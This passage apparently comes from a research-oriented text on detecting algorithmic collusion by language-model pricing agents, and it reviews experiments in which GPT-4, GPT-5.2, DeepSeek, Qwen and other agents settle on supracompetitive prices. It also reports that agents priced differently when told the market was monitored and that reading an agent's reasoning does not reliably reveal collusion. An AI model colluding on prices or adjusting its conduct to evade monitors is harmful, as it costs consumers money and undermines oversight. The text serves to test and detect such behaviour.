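A language-model agent doesn't need to learn prices from scratch. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, last revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer placed pairs of GPT-4 agents in the 2020 market for 300 periods. In each period, an agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximize long-run profit, the agent's cost, the results of the last 100 periods and the plans the agent had written for itself. The prompt did not mention collusion.

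Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the prompt, P1 and P2, in 21 runs each. P1 ended with an instruction not to take actions that would undermine profitability. P2 encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more units sold. Both led to supracompetitive prices, but P1 prices were higher, and some exceeded the monopoly price. In February 2026, a rerun of P1 with GPT-5.2 produced an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 0.43.

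Three things can produce high prices in language-model agents without a punishment scheme, even though these agents have no initial Q-table or decaying exploration rate. The wording of the prompt may encourage caution. The model may have absorbed habits or beliefs about pricing from its training text. It may also copy or round numbers in its prompt. An evaluator can test for these by changing the wording, the model or the numbers, respectively.

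#### Changing the model

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same prompts. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, but only P1 prices averaged above the competitive level.

The test for punishment gave a different result. Fish and colleagues had measured how closely an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. A positive coefficient means that an agent tends to charge less after its rival has charged less.

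| Prompt | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.103 | 0.077 |
| P2 | 0.022 | 0.165 |

With GPT-4, the prompt that led to higher prices also led to stronger responses, which fits a reward-punishment scheme, but with DeepSeek the higher-price prompt led to weaker ones. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* casts further doubt on this measure. It reports a coefficient of 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b when the model's instructions gave weight only to current profit. Such an agent has no reason to punish, so a positive coefficient is not enough to show punishment.

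Prices differ greatly between models. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), which tested nine model families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically scored above the monopoly benchmark under both of the study's prompts, while Llama-3.1 8B priced below cost in most runs under one of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes the propensity to collude as a property of the model. Markets that mixed models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market only when every firm used a different model. Q-learners, by contrast, lost most of their profit gain when rematched. High prices among language models therefore seem to depend less than those among Q-learners on what the agents learned about a particular partner.

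#### Changing the words

Fish and colleagues also changed P2 to state that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685, but this is a weak test of patience because an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit and can still sustain collusion. A better control would be to tell the agent that only this period's profit counts.

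Even a large effect can be hard to interpret. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairs of patient agents that were told to avoid collusion, but not told how, charged 1.04 on average, 29 percent below the competitive price. Each agent could have earned more by raising its price. Short-sighted agents given the same instruction charged 1.03. The instruction seems to have lowered prices regardless of why they were high, so the drop is not evidence that the patient agents had been punishing price cuts.

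Garra compared a change in wording with a change in profits, using seven runs per condition. Telling P1 agents that the market was monitored lowered the CI from 0.57 to 0.24. Deducting a penalty for high prices from their profits, without telling them, lowered it to 0.08. The agents could notice the penalty only through their profits, which suggests that they adjust their prices to results rather than simply following a habit set by the prompt.

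#### Changing the numbers

Currency units should not affect strategy. If every price and cost is ten times as high, a pair in equilibrium should charge ten times as much and keep the same CI. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* applied this test to six open-weight models, one of them both with and without reasoning. Rescaling changed the CI in six of the seven cases, so a rule tied to particular numbers probably influenced the prices in those six.

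Another test added the line "Reference price: 1.34." to the prompts of small models that had learned to price through reinforcement learning. Twelve of the 19 policies then charged that price instead of the one they had learned.

### Forcing price cuts in copied markets

The same study adapted the forced deviation test to agents whose replies are partly random. The evaluator copies a running market, including each agent's history, notes and random seeds. In the copy, one agent cuts its price by 10 percent, and both versions continue. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, its price is also about 10 percent lower in the copy, so it has matched the cut in full.

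Fixing the random seeds doesn't always make a language model repeat its replies. Copies without a forced price cut gave the same reply in 94 to 98 percent of calls when the experimenters ran the model themselves, but in only 23 to 45 percent through OpenAI's service. These differences add noise, so the evaluator needs more repetitions. The response to a forced cut also has to exceed the response of a firm that only maximizes current profit.

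GPT-5.2 passed this part of the test with the prompt from Fish and colleagues. It matched a 10 percent price cut in full, while a firm maximizing current profit would have matched only 37 percent of the cut. It was the only one of nine prompted pricing agents to respond this way. But only two of eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. GPT-5.2 seems to have a rule that could punish price cuts, but it rarely coordinated on high prices that the rule could protect.

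#### Identical prices with different rules

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* gives its clearest demonstration with Qwen3-0.6B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to set prices against different opponents. After training, each version played against a copy of itself. The table gives results from one training run per opponent, with the effect on profit measured in units of one period's competitive profit.

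| Opponent in training | CI | Δ | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Effect of the cut on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0% | Unclear |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0% | +0.39 |
| The rival that often undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 100% | −0.18 |

The model trained against tit-for-tat learned that its own price cuts would be costly. It never learned to respond to a rival's cut, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. Two copies of this model therefore keep their prices high, although neither would punish the other for a cut. The model trained against the undercutting rival learned to match price cuts, so its copies can deter some of them. Both models charge twice their cost, so their prices and profits are almost identical, and only the forced cut distinguishes them.

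The deterrence is weak. Only four of nine training runs against the undercutting rival produced copies that kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even when the rival matched them, so these pairs are not in equilibrium.

The result also depends on the history in the prompt. After the experimenters held both prices at twice cost for eight periods, a 10 percent cut became profitable in all but one of the Qwen3 pairs that had trained against this rival without forced price wars. An evaluator should therefore repeat the test from several histories that lead to the same current prices.

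### Stated reasons as evidence

Unlike Q-tables, language models can explain their prices. To test whether the explanations affect pricing, Fish and colleagues restarted their GPT-4 sessions from early periods, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and erased its other notes. Across 3,024 restarts, the agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039. Sentences that recommended undercutting lowered it by 0.038. The researchers erased the notes in both experiments, so the erasure cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

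This is good evidence that written plans influence prices, but the effect is small, less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The restarts cover only periods 2 to 13, so they don't show what keeps prices high after agents have settled. And if an agent's plans mention avoiding a price war, that isn't evidence that its rival would start one.

Other agents write about retaliation without retaliating. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but did not retaliate, while GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 46 percent and did respond to price cuts. *Faithful yet Collusive* argues that monitors cannot reliably detect collusion by reading a model's reasoning, even when that reasoning is faithful. An agent's stated reasons are most useful for choosing which price cuts to force and which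 sentences to change.
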